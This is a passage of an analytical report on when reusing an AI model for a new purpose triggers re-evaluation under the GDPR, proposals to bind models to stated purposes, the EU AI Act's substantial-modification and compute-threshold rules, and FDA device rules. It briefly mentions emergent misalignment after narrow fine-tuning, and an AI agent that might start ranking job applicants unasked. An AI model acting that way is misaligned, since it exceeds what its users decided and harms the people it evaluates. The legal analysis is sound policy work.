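Move B fits it well. The hospital stays in charge and the patients are the same, but the model now sends replies that no nurse has read, so the risk has changed even if the stated purpose has not. The hospital would have to revisit its assessment, even though the move might raise few objections under a compatibility test.

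In Moves A and C, a new organisation becomes the controller, so it starts with its own assessment instead of reviewing the old one. The second hospital processes health data, probably on a large scale. The insurer does too, and it also evaluates people to make important decisions about them. Because the insurer now processes the applicants' data, its assessment under Article 35 must consider them. The compatibility test does not require this because it focuses on the original patients.

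Even so, this is a weak form of re-evaluation. The duty to review depends on a change in risk, and the controller usually judges whether the risk has changed. Article 35 does not require a performance test, so the second hospital could complete the paperwork without running the sorter on a sample of its own messages. The controller must consult the regulator beforehand only if its assessment shows a high risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, and it has no general duty to publish the result.

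The first hospital has to do even less if the sorter is anonymous. Handing it over is then not processing personal data, so the hospital needs no impact assessment covering what the insurer will do with it. While developing the sorter, the hospital could choose to follow the CNIL's advice to anticipate how other organisations might deploy it.

### Changes to the law

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. One of them, Article 88c, concerned companies that rely on legitimate interests to process personal data for AI. A discussion paper from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, describes it as covering both the development and the operation of AI systems, so it would matter for reuse as well as training.

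In April 2026, governments opposed adding the article at all, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But the negotiating position they later agreed on, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October, includes a version of the article, numbered 88bis.

Critics and reporters describe this version differently. The privacy campaign group noyb, founded by Max Schrems, says in *AI* that companies could use almost any personal data they hold as long as it is "in the context of AI", and that the safeguards in the text already exist elsewhere in the GDPR. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that companies would still rely on Article 6 and that people would keep a right to object, though he calls the legal basis shaky. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital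 Omnibus*, mentions new safeguards for using sensitive data in training.

Even on noyb's reading, the change mainly concerns the legal basis for processing, which the GDPR treats as a separate requirement from purpose limitation. A company with a legitimate interest in training a model could therefore still face the argument that people gave it their data for an incompatible purpose.

The governments also rejected a proposal that could have widened the anonymous-model gap. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. White explains that information would not necessarily have counted as personal even if someone could use it to identify a person. More data, and perhaps more models, would have fallen outside the GDPR. The Council's position keeps the current definition and adds provisions on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes.

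Another part of the package would alter purpose limitation directly. The GDPR already favours the reuse of data for scientific research, and a Council of the EU draft from early 2026 makes explicit that researchers would not need to apply the compatibility test if they had appropriate safeguards. How much this would help AI developers depends on what counts as research. A later Council paper proposed criteria such as independence, a contribution to public well-being and transparent, verifiable results. The EDPB has drafted its own research guidelines, which were open for comment until 25 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*.

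None of the Omnibus changes to the GDPR is law yet. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which it must negotiate a final text with the Council. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position.

The UK has already changed its rules through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which added Article 8A to the UK's version of the GDPR. The Act's main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026. Article 8A keeps essentially the same five factors but adds a list of purposes that automatically count as compatible, including detecting crime, responding to emergencies and protecting vulnerable people. Pricing insurance and training commercial AI are not on the list, so a British hospital that wanted to share identifiable messages for either purpose would still need to pass the test, get patients' consent or find another exemption.

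## The proposal to limit trained models to a stated purpose

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want the law to limit the trained model itself to a stated purpose, even if its weights contain no personal data. This would close the gap that data protection law leaves for anonymous models. They developed the proposal in papers published in 2024 and 2025, mostly using one example.

### A voice model leaves the clinic

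A research group at a public university hospital wants to diagnose psychiatric illness from speech. Patients volunteer voice recordings and anonymised medical records, and the group trains a model that predicts conditions such as depression or anxiety from a recording. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier assume that nobody can identify the patients from the training data or the model's weights.

The group then sells the model to an insurance company, which records calls to its hotline, runs the model on them and uses the results to assess applicants. The GDPR applies to this last step, but applicants who refuse consent are unlikely to get a policy. The insurer could also build the model into a larger one that outputs only a general risk score. The score would partly depend on a prediction of depression, but the insurer would never need to store or display that prediction.

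If the hospital gave the insurer the anonymised recordings, the insurer could train its own model instead and reach the same result. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier consider this realistic because UK Biobank, which holds health data that volunteers donated for research, reportedly shared anonymised datasets with insurers.

Software of this kind already exists. Kintsugi, a Californian company, told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product could detect signs of depression and anxiety in 20 seconds of speech. The software ran in the background of a medical call, "invisible to the patient", and prompted the clinician to ask further questions. According to AI Directory, the company announced on 11 February 2026 that it was closing because it had not obtained FDA clearance in time. Kintsugi said it had spent $30 million and would make its core work open source so that the work would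 not "sit on a shelf". TechYes' *Depression detecting ai kintsugi clinical ai startup shut down* (2026) points out that little would now prevent employers or insurers from using such a model outside healthcare, though it does not name anyone who has. heise online's *AI models*, an interview with the two authors, reports that another company already offers employers software to recognise depressed job applicants by their voices.

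### One rule for models and one for datasets

The rule for models limits their training, use and transfer to the purposes for which the training data was collected. The insurer could therefore use its copy of the voice model only for psychiatric research and treatment. Using it to assess applicants would be illegal, even as a hidden component of a larger system.

The rule for datasets covers the case where the insurer gets the recordings. Anyone who trains a model on a dataset would have to prove why the data was originally collected, and would have to train and use the model in line with that purpose. The rule would also apply to anonymous data, but only once someone starts training on it.

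In *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle*, a German version of one of their papers, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) focus their proposed rule on the step between training and use, when someone stores a model or passes it on. They focus there because the GDPR does not cover that step for anonymous models.

The proposal is less clear about how closely a new purpose has to match the old one. The dataset rule in the 2024 preprint requires the new use to follow the original purpose, while the version on Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's website requires only that the two be compatible. The preprint leaves the choice for later research, but it argues against borrowing the GDPR's five-factor test on the grounds that the test is much too vague.

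### Trust, power and prediction

The argument from trust concerns the people whose data is used to train a model. Patients who donate recordings to improve psychiatric care do not generally expect to help an insurer assess applicants, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier think patients' expectations deserve respect even after the data is anonymised. If volunteers feel betrayed, fewer may take part in future studies. This is plausible, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier do not estimate how many would stop volunteering. They also argue that models built under the GDPR's research exemptions should be used only for research.

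A model trained on a few patients can be used on anyone whose voice someone can record. Supporters of the proposal think this gives its owner power over other people even before the owner uses it. In their view, it would therefore be too late to wait until an insurer uses the model to score somebody and then rely on that person to complain. Violations are hard to prove, the damage in a single case is often minor, and few people go to court. People applying for a job or a flat may also have to accept the use of such a model to be considered.

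The remaining argument is about the privacy of the people the model is later applied to. Suppose a social media company trains a model on data from 1,000 users to predict alcohol abuse, in order to show information about prevention programmes to those who might need it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out that the company can make the same prediction about user 1,001, who was not in the training data. An employer that gets the model can learn something private about a job applicant without any leak or theft. They call this a violation of "predictive privacy". Ruschemeier told heise online that consent and the right to object are the wrong instruments for this problem, since each person in the data in effect decides for everyone else.

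All three arguments are more about the harm a model can do when it works than when it fails. If the voice model guessed at random, the insurer might still treat people unfairly, but it would learn nothing about their health and gain no real power to predict it. The argument from trust applies even to an inaccurate model, because patients could still object to the insurer having it. The German paper gives the example of skin cancer detection software. Better training photographs help it work on all skin types, but they do not stop an insurer from using it to discriminate.

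The proposal does much less to address models that fail. The preprint gives "medical care" as an example of a stated purpose. Under that purpose, Moves A and B would both comply with the rule, no matter how badly the hospital's message sorter performed.

### Registration and hosted access

In the abstract of their 2025 paper, quoted by The Living Library, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call today's purpose limitation "often impossible to enforce" for powerful AI models. A new rule of the same kind would have the same problem, so they also propose a set of procedures.

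Anyone who trains or reuses a model would first trace the purpose of its training data, including anonymised data obtained from someone else. They would also assess in advance how others could use the model, including unintended uses. For the voice model, the research group would have to consider uses in insurance and hiring even if it only wanted to help psychiatrists.

If the assessment finds a high-risk secondary use, the developer has to register the model with a central authority, which lists it in a public database. High-risk uses include those on the EU AI Act's list, and developers would also be expected to register models that could affect very many people. Because registration depends on what a model could be used for, a small medical project might have to register while a larger but less adaptable system would not.

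A developer would need the authority's permission before publishing the weights of a registered model. The authority could instead require hosted access, where the model stays on the developer's computers and outsiders send it inputs and receive its outputs. The hospital could then refuse to serve an insurer but let independent researchers examine the model. If the authority allowed publication, the developer would publish the risk assessment with the model, and the original purpose would bind everyone who used, changed or republished the model.

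Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier say this would make open source more ethically and politically acceptable, but a model released on these terms would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Mühlhoff told heise online that open data needs similar purpose-limited licences. Open Future's *NOODL. An experiment in equitable data licensing* (2026) examines a tiered licence for African language datasets, a related attempt to move away from identical terms for everyone.

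Hosted access would be the easiest part of the plan to enforce, since an insurer can't misuse a file it does not have. But it relies on the host staying in business. Kintsugi provided its voice analysis through a hosted online interface and chose to release the technology when it closed. If an authority had forbidden the release, someone else would have had to run the servers, or the model would have been lost. A host also sees only the recordings it receives and the scores it sends back, so it could not easily tell whether a telehealth company was passing the scores on to an insurer.

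Tracing data may also be difficult. Open-source releases often lack a clear record of how developers trained, validated and tested a model, said Nicholas Cummins, who studies speech analysis at King's College London, according to TechYes. The preprint also does not settle when a developer has to state a purpose or how to document it. The Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of a later talk by its authors lists the criteria for registering and restricting models as work still to do.

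### Broadly worded purposes

A developer could weaken the rule by stating a very broad purpose. If the research group wrote "health" instead of "diagnosing depression in psychiatric patients", an insurer might claim that phoning customers to offer them therapy fell within that purpose. The insurer would then already have the model when it set their premiums.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier acknowledge that purposes can be more or less abstract, so they would give a democratically accountable body, rather than developers, the final say over which purposes are acceptable, using a list of permitted ones. They point to the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for sharing health data, as evidence that the idea is not radical. The version they discuss permits uses such as monitoring public health, producing statistics and testing medical algorithms. It prohibits using the data for advertising, or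 for decisions that exclude people from insurance or change their premiums.

This is a good answer for the voice model, because if insurance pricing were on a list of prohibited purposes, it would not matter how vaguely the hospital had described its project. The answer is weaker for harmful uses that nobody thought to list, and Ruschemeier herself told heise online that the scheme's permitted purposes are very broad. She also thinks it is unclear how anyone would control anonymised data once its recipient had passed it on. The proposal leaves its own list of permitted purposes to a separate paper.

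### Base models and inherited data

The proposal is harder to apply to general-purpose models because they have no single purpose to state. The law firm Cripps argues that the traditional way of applying purpose limitation cannot work for generative AI.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier think general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable or widely used models, should be limited to stated purposes too. They accept that this would rule out models with open-ended purposes. The law would instead list the purposes, organisations and settings for which such models are acceptable. It is hard to see how long that list should be. People use one model to write letters, translate, program and summarise medical notes, so a list that allowed all of this would exclude very little. A short list would ban many ordinary, harmless uses.

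A fine-tuned model such as the hospital's sorter is built on a base model trained on data collected for other purposes. The proposal's definition does not cover cases where different parts of the training data had different purposes.

One reading is that a model may serve any of those purposes. A base model trained on the web could then do almost anything, because people publish text for almost every reason. The insurer could also mix the clinic's recordings with its own data and claim the purpose of its own data, which Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier clearly want to prevent. The other reading is that every use must fit the purposes of all the data. A recipe, a court judgment and a forum post about a divorce have no purpose in common, so a model trained on all three would have no permitted use. Even the hospital's original use of its sorter would break the rule.

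Ordinary company data can also be a problem. Funta and Kohlenz note that businesses rarely collect customer data explicitly to train models. Ruschemeier told heise online that large technology companies should have to know and prove where their training data comes from. That would help with future base models, but a company can know where a web page came from without knowing which models it may be used to train.

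A narrower rule would avoid most of this by binding a fine-tuned model to the purpose of the data added during fine-tuning and dealing with the base model separately. The sorter would be limited to patient care because it was fine-tuned on patients' messages, and the insurer could not have it. This rule would not hold base models to the purposes of their data, but it would protect the people whose trust the hospital is most directly responsible for.

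### Reuse that would help people

A model may turn out to be useful for something its developers did not expect. A voice model built for psychiatrists might help a crisis line decide which callers to answer first, or help detect a different illness. Limiting the model to its stated purpose could prevent such uses. Purpose limitation for personal data has long faced a similar objection, and Grafenstein (2018) notes in a book on that rule that people usually see it as a barrier to innovation. As a lawyer advising start-ups, he had seen legal requirements clash with the way start-ups develop products, but he concluded that the principle can leave companies enough room to innovate, according to HIIG's *The principle of purpose limitation in data protection laws* (2018).

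Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would accept basic research as a valid purpose, so scientists could look for patterns without knowing in advance what they would find. Anyone who wanted to put the resulting model to practical use for another purpose would need a new review. This makes the proposal less strict than the definition suggests and closer to a system of permits, in which an authority decides whether the new purpose is acceptable. The crisis line would need a safety evaluation as well.

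Permits take time, and some developers will abandon a useful project instead of applying for one. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier consider these drawbacks justified partly because they think the social benefits of AI are still speculative in most areas while the harms are proven. That is too sweeping, at least for medicine. Ruschemeier told heise online that AI is already improving treatment to some extent, for example in medical imaging. Their argument from trust is a better reply, because patients who know that their data will stay in medicine may be willing to share more of it. They also want to concentrate the restrictions on powerful companies and risky uses, which would spare many harmless projects if the authority chose well what to restrict.

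### Regulating the insurer instead

A simpler alternative would be to forbid insurers from using predictions of mental illness. Such a law would not require a register of models or a history of their training data, and it would apply to every insurer, wherever its software came from.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that harmful uses are easy to hide. They imagine a model that predicts hepatitis B from social media data and ends up inside a hiring system. The system outputs only whether to invite each applicant to an interview, and it does not record any prediction of hepatitis. A rejected applicant could hardly prove that the system contained the model. They conclude that the law should control the model before it reaches the employer.

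Hidden reuse is also a problem for the proposed purpose limitation. If inspectors cannot find the hepatitis model in the hiring system, they cannot tell that the employer has broken it either. The proposal has an advantage only where it prevents the employer from obtaining the model, for instance through hosted access. Supervising one hospital is easier than supervising every company that might want its model. Ruschemeier told heise online that models are easier to regulate than datasets because they need a certain infrastructure. That argument is more convincing for the largest models than for small fine-tuned ones, which anyone can copy once the weights are public.

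The rule also wouldn't stop an insurer from building its own voice model to set prices. The insurer could record its customers' calls, tell them it will use the recordings for pricing, and train the model on the recordings and the customers' later claims. The data and the model would have the same purpose, so the insurer would satisfy both definitions. Applicants with depression would be no better off than if the insurer had obtained the model from the hospital.

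Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier can still object to this model, because the German paper requires a purpose to be legitimate as well as stated in advance. But their objection then depends on deciding that pricing insurance by predicted depression is unacceptable, and the origin of the data no longer matters. A rule based on that decision would regulate a harmful use directly, although it would apply earlier than most such laws.

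The arguments from power and privacy support this kind of regulation because they apply equally to the insurer's own model and the hospital's. Only the argument from trust gives a reason to limit a model to the purpose of its training data, because only the hospital's patients gave their recordings for a different purpose. A legislature could therefore ban the insurer's use to protect applicants, and separately restrict the hospital's model to respect the purpose for which patients gave their recordings.

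## When the EU AI Act requires a new assessment

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly regulates uses of AI. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and sets strict safety duties for others that it calls high-risk. A change of use can bring a system under these duties even if the model's weights stay the same, but many changes of use have no legal effect.

### Intended purpose and high risk

Most of the Act applies to AI systems, meaning complete products, rather than to the models inside them. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III lists their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets a loan as examples, and the annex also includes pricing life and health insurance. Other systems are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that an outside body must already check under EU safety law.

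Most duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. A hospital that builds a message sorter for its own staff is therefore a provider. Before putting a high-risk system into use, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. For most uses in Annex III, including insurance pricing, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside inspector. Deployers, who use a system under their own authority, have lighter duties.

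Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". The provider specifies this in its instructions, advertising, statements and technical documentation. The provider writes all of these, so it might try to avoid the high-risk duties by wording them carefully.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) would make this harder. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would count those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. For instance, a chatbot company that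 forbids recruitment in its terms but advertises the chatbot with a film of a manager ranking CVs would not have excluded that use.

A broad description therefore has a drawback here that it lacks in data protection law, where it mainly gives the developer more freedom. But it can also save work later. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), written by the information systems professor Daniel Schnurr for the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that providers can choose strategically how much the first conformity assessment covers. The more uses it covers, the fewer later changes will need a new one.

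The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year, but it does not appear to have published it by early December. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which covers changes made by other companies.

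### Taking over the provider's duties

Under Article 25(1), a deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

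Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. In CERRE's example, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then uses the system to choose existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification.

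Article 43(4) of the Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the current deployer keeps using the system and does not distribute it. Under Recital 128, a system whose purpose changes counts as a new AI system and needs a new assessment. The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to product law, allows companies to reuse old tests for anything the change did not affect. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications. This resembles the pre-agreed change plans for medical devices.

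Combining these provisions gives the following results.

| Old use | New use | Conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Not high-risk | Not high-risk | None |
| Not high-risk | High-risk | A first assessment, by whoever changed the purpose |
| High-risk | A different high-risk use | A new assessment, unless the old one covered the new use |
| High-risk | The same use somewhere else | Usually none |

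The first row covers many cases. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a 2025 paper by law professor Hacker and Oxford management professor Holweg, notes that car insurance and housing are not high-risk uses. A company could therefore take a chatbot that recommends films and use it to price car insurance without a new assessment under these rules.

When another company takes over as provider of a system, the original provider still has to help the new one. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, this includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

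This exemption does little to bind a system to its purpose. It protects the original provider from extra work, but Article 25 does not forbid the new use. A company that ignored the restriction would still have to assess the system, and might have less information for doing so. CERRE adds that the exemption leaves several questions open, including what form the restriction must take and whether the provider must back it up with technical safeguards. The Act also does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider.

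### The effect on people's rights

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system listed in Annex III. The requirement applies to public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, and to any company that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

The deployer must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what specific harm they could suffer. It must also plan human oversight and decide what to do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. If any of this changes, the deployer must update the assessment. In similar cases, it can rely on an earlier one.

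This addresses the worry about models that work but do harm more directly than a test of accuracy does. It requires the insurer in Move C to identify the applicants who could lose cover. But the Act sets no level of harm at which the insurer has to stop. The insurer must notify a supervisory authority of the results, but does not need the authority's approval.

### The hospital's three moves

It is unclear whether the original message sorter is high-risk. Annex III lists emergency patient triage, but a tool that sorts routine messages may fall outside that category. The sorter could also be a medical device if the hospital intends it to inform treatment decisions.

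In Move A, the second hospital uses the sorter for the same job. If the sorter is not high-risk, the Act requires nothing new. If it is, the second hospital becomes a deployer, so it must follow the instructions and monitor how the sorter performs. A public hospital may also need to assess the effect on patients' rights if the sorter is high-risk under Annex III. The sorter probably does not need a new conformity assessment, because its purpose is the same and nobody has changed the system. The second hospital could therefore start using the sorter without testing it on any of the hospital's own messages.

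This result could change if the first hospital declared that the sorter was only for its own patients. An intended purpose includes the context of use, so using the sorter elsewhere might then count as a new purpose. CERRE discusses a similar case, where the retailer extends its unchanged hiring system from entry-level jobs to every job in the company, and finds the answer unclear.

CERRE also describes how a system can get worse without anyone modifying it. In a hypothetical hospital, one system gives patients a risk score before surgery, and another uses that score to decide how readily to sound an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider retrains it on more recent patients, under a plan it declared in advance. The update improves accuracy for elderly patients, but the alarm system now receives scores unlike those its provider tested it on, and it may miss patients who are deteriorating.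 Possibly neither provider has made a substantial modification. The same gap affects Move A, where the new patients change the inputs but not the software.

Whether Move B requires a new assessment depends on what the replies are for. If they only confirm appointments or explain how to renew a prescription, the system probably stays outside the high-risk category. The hospital must make sure patients know they are dealing with AI, but the Act does not require it to test the replies. If the hospital intends the model to advise patients on their symptoms, the system is probably a medical device. If device law also requires an outside check, the system is high-risk and needs a conformity assessment for its new purpose. The two uses can be hard to separate, because a patient may answer an appointment reminder by describing chest pain.

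Move C clearly triggers new duties if the insurer sells life or health insurance. Hacker and Holweg list both among the uses that make a company the provider of a high-risk system. The insurer would have to carry out a conformity assessment and examine the effect on applicants' rights. The Act exempts some preparatory tasks, but that exemption would not apply even if the score only prepares a human's decision, because the system profiles individuals.

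For Move C, the Act comes close to a rule of reuse after re-evaluation. The insurer could not rely on the hospital's tests, because it would have to show that the scores were accurate enough for pricing insurance. If the scores were accurate enough and the insurer met the other requirements, it could go ahead. The Act requires more here than it does for routine replies in Move B, even though a wrong reply could injure a patient directly. If the insurer sold only car insurance, it would not need a conformity assessment, even if it charged drivers more because of their predicted illnesses.

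### One third of the original compute

The Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, whatever products the models end up in. These providers must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

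The Act does not specify when someone who fine-tunes another company's model takes on these duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) say that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP) used to train the original model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), this test never applies to the original provider, whose own fine-tuning counts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

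The guidelines give an approximate formula for the training compute of many large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters, which are mostly weights, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves P the same, so the comparison depends only on the number of tokens. To exceed a third of the original compute, someone would have to fine-tune the model on more than a third as many tokens as its developers used to train it.

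One of the Commission's examples is a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens. Training it took about 6 × 1.7 billion × 36 trillion, or 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold of one third is about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes this model on 3,000 messages averaging 200 tokens, in three passes. That makes 1.8 million tokens and takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The threshold is nearly seven million times higher, so the hospital would need about 20 billion messages to reach it the same way.

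Companies often keep their training compute secret, so if the fine-tuner cannot find out or estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. Even if the hospital fine-tuned a hypothetical systemic-risk model with a trillion parameters on the same messages, it would use only about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 1/300,000 of the threshold.

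The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet its criterion and describes it as forward-looking. Some intensive training could meet it, however. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that training after the initial stage may have accounted for 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. That would be two thirds of the compute used in the initial stage, so a company that trained somebody else's model to the same extent would be well over the threshold.

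None of the three moves comes close to the threshold. Moves A and C can use the weights as they are, which takes no training compute. Move B might need some fine-tuning on past replies, but no hospital has the billions of replies it would take to reach the threshold. A company that did exceed it would have duties only for its modification. For most models these duties concern documentation and copyright, and only the duties for systemic risk require evaluating the model.

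The Commission chose compute because companies can estimate it fairly easily, and set a relative threshold so that small models would not be at a disadvantage. But the amount of compute used to train a model is a weak guide to what it learned. Hacker and Holweg object that even a small amount of fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task starts to behave harmfully in other ways.

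### Two proposals for a better trigger

Hacker and Holweg imagine a company that fine-tunes a powerful general-purpose model on hate speech to make a chatbot. If the Act covered only original providers, nobody would have to evaluate the chatbot. The company that made the base model did not do the fine-tuning, and the Act does not treat a chatbot as high-risk merely because it produces hate speech.

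They would keep the compute threshold but add what they call consequence scanning, a structured review of how a modification could cause harm. A company would become a provider if its modification crossed the threshold or the review found a major new risk. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would usually pass the review, but fine-tuning on hate speech would not, nor would fine-tuning a model for housing or car insurance on data that misrepresents some groups of people. This would catch some harmful changes even when neither the old use nor the new one is high-risk.

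They also consider a stricter rule that would treat all fine-tuning as substantial until thorough tests showed that the risks had not materially changed. They think this rule fits the Act's purpose better, but fear that many smaller companies would lack the skills or staff to test every time. They propose instead that the developer of the base model test it on standard benchmarks, and that the company adapting it test it in the setting where people will use it.

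That division is sensible, because the hospital knows its patients and the model's developer does not. The weaker part of the proposal is the review that decides whether a company becomes a provider. Emergent misalignment is hard to predict from the training data, so a hospital that reads through its nurses' labels and sees nothing alarming may conclude that there is no major risk, even though only a test of the finished model would reveal one. The hospital also has a reason not to look closely, since finding a major risk could make it a provider, and Hacker and Holweg themselves advise companies to arrange their roles and contracts to avoid that.

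Liability could encourage testing where the Act doesn't require it. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market can be liable as its manufacturer. The directive covers death, injury and damage to consumers' property or data, so it may help a patient whose heart attack a modified sorter missed. It does not cover discrimination and would not compensate an applicant for a higher premium, though national law might.

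CERRE focuses on high-risk systems. It would count a change as substantial if it added functions that created new or greater risks, or if it significantly affected the system's performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. It wants the Commission to publish lists of changes that do and do not qualify. It also wants the Commission to consider changes outside the model, such as new tools, weaker filters or less human supervision. It would presume that moving from one Annex III use to another is substantial, but asks for guidance on when a system expands within a single use.

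CERRE's criteria describe how systems change better than a compute threshold does. Connecting the hospital's model to a system that sends messages automatically could matter much more than another round of training. But most of the criteria would not cover Move A, because they depend on a change to the system. If performance at the second hospital is worse only because the patients are different, nobody has added a function or weakened a filter.

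CERRE mainly fears that a low threshold would make companies reluctant to improve their products, since each update could require another assessment. It also worries that ordinary users would become providers by accident, such as HR staff who ask a general chatbot to summarise CVs or teachers who use one to draft exam questions. CERRE does not estimate what any of this would cost, and its series of papers received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in lighter rules. But it also suggests a periodic check of whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, and this check would add to companies' work.

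Hacker and Holweg read the rule on changed purposes more strictly. In their view, an HR department that runs a few candidates through ChatGPT for initial screening immediately makes its company the provider of a high-risk system, even if someone checks the results by hand. They think companies can easily avoid this by training their staff. CERRE agrees that a purpose-built recruiting tool would be high-risk, but is less sure about employees who use a general assistant while ranking candidates themselves. The strict reading protects applicants from casual screening by an untested system. But it would also require companies that never decided to adopt a recruiting tool to complete a conformity assessment, and many of them would probably ignore the rule.

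CERRE sees a further problem with AI agents, which can choose their own steps towards a goal. An agent asked to fill a vacancy might start ranking applicants without being told to. The rule on changed purposes assumes that somebody decided on the new use, and CERRE wants the Commission to explain who would be responsible when nobody did.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed both dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for those products. One reason for the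 delay was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards companies would use to show compliance.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Act would therefore not yet require an insurer that carried out Move C today to do a conformity assessment or an assessment of applicants' rights.

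The Commission's draft guidelines describe an exemption for high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date. The exemption lasts until someone significantly changes the system's design, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An old sorter from a private company might therefore keep its exemption if it moves to another private hospital, since a new group of patients does not change its design.

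## Evidence from medicine on devices and drugs put to new uses

Medical regulators have dealt with changes of use for decades, and they treat devices and drugs differently. In the US, a company must go back to the FDA before selling a medical device for a substantially different use, but a doctor can usually prescribe an approved drug for a different illness without asking the FDA.

### New uses for a cleared device

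Most AI devices reach the US market through a process called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of the 1,430 AI devices authorised by the end of 2025 came this way.

The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) explains that a company needs a new 510(k) before selling a device with a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, even if it improves them. The company also needs one for a "major change or modification in the intended use", whether or not it has altered the device itself. The company makes the initial decision, and the FDA acknowledges that manufacturers sometimes interpret "major" and "significant" differently from the agency.

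Suppose a company sold the hospital's message sorter as a cleared medical device. In Move A, it could sell the sorter to a second hospital without a new FDA submission, as long as the patients there fell within the cleared use. Move B would probably need new clearance, because advising patients is a different use from sorting an inbox for nurses. Move C would probably be outside the FDA's authority, because US law defines a medical device by its medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment, and pricing insurance is not a medical purpose.

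A new submission may not involve a clinical trial. A device can be substantially equivalent only to one with the same intended use, so the company has to find an existing device that already does the new job or take a more demanding route. If it finds such a device, it has to show that the two are alike, but not that patients benefit. According to the medical reference service epocrates, only 34 of 1,357 authorised AI devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and 12 had results on the US trial register. Companies may have run other tests, such as checking accuracy on stored scans, but those do not show what happens to patients once doctors rely on the output.

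The duty to seek clearance falls on companies that sell devices. US law generally lets doctors use a legally marketed device for a condition outside its clearance, so devices differ less from drugs than it first appears.

### Changes agreed in advance

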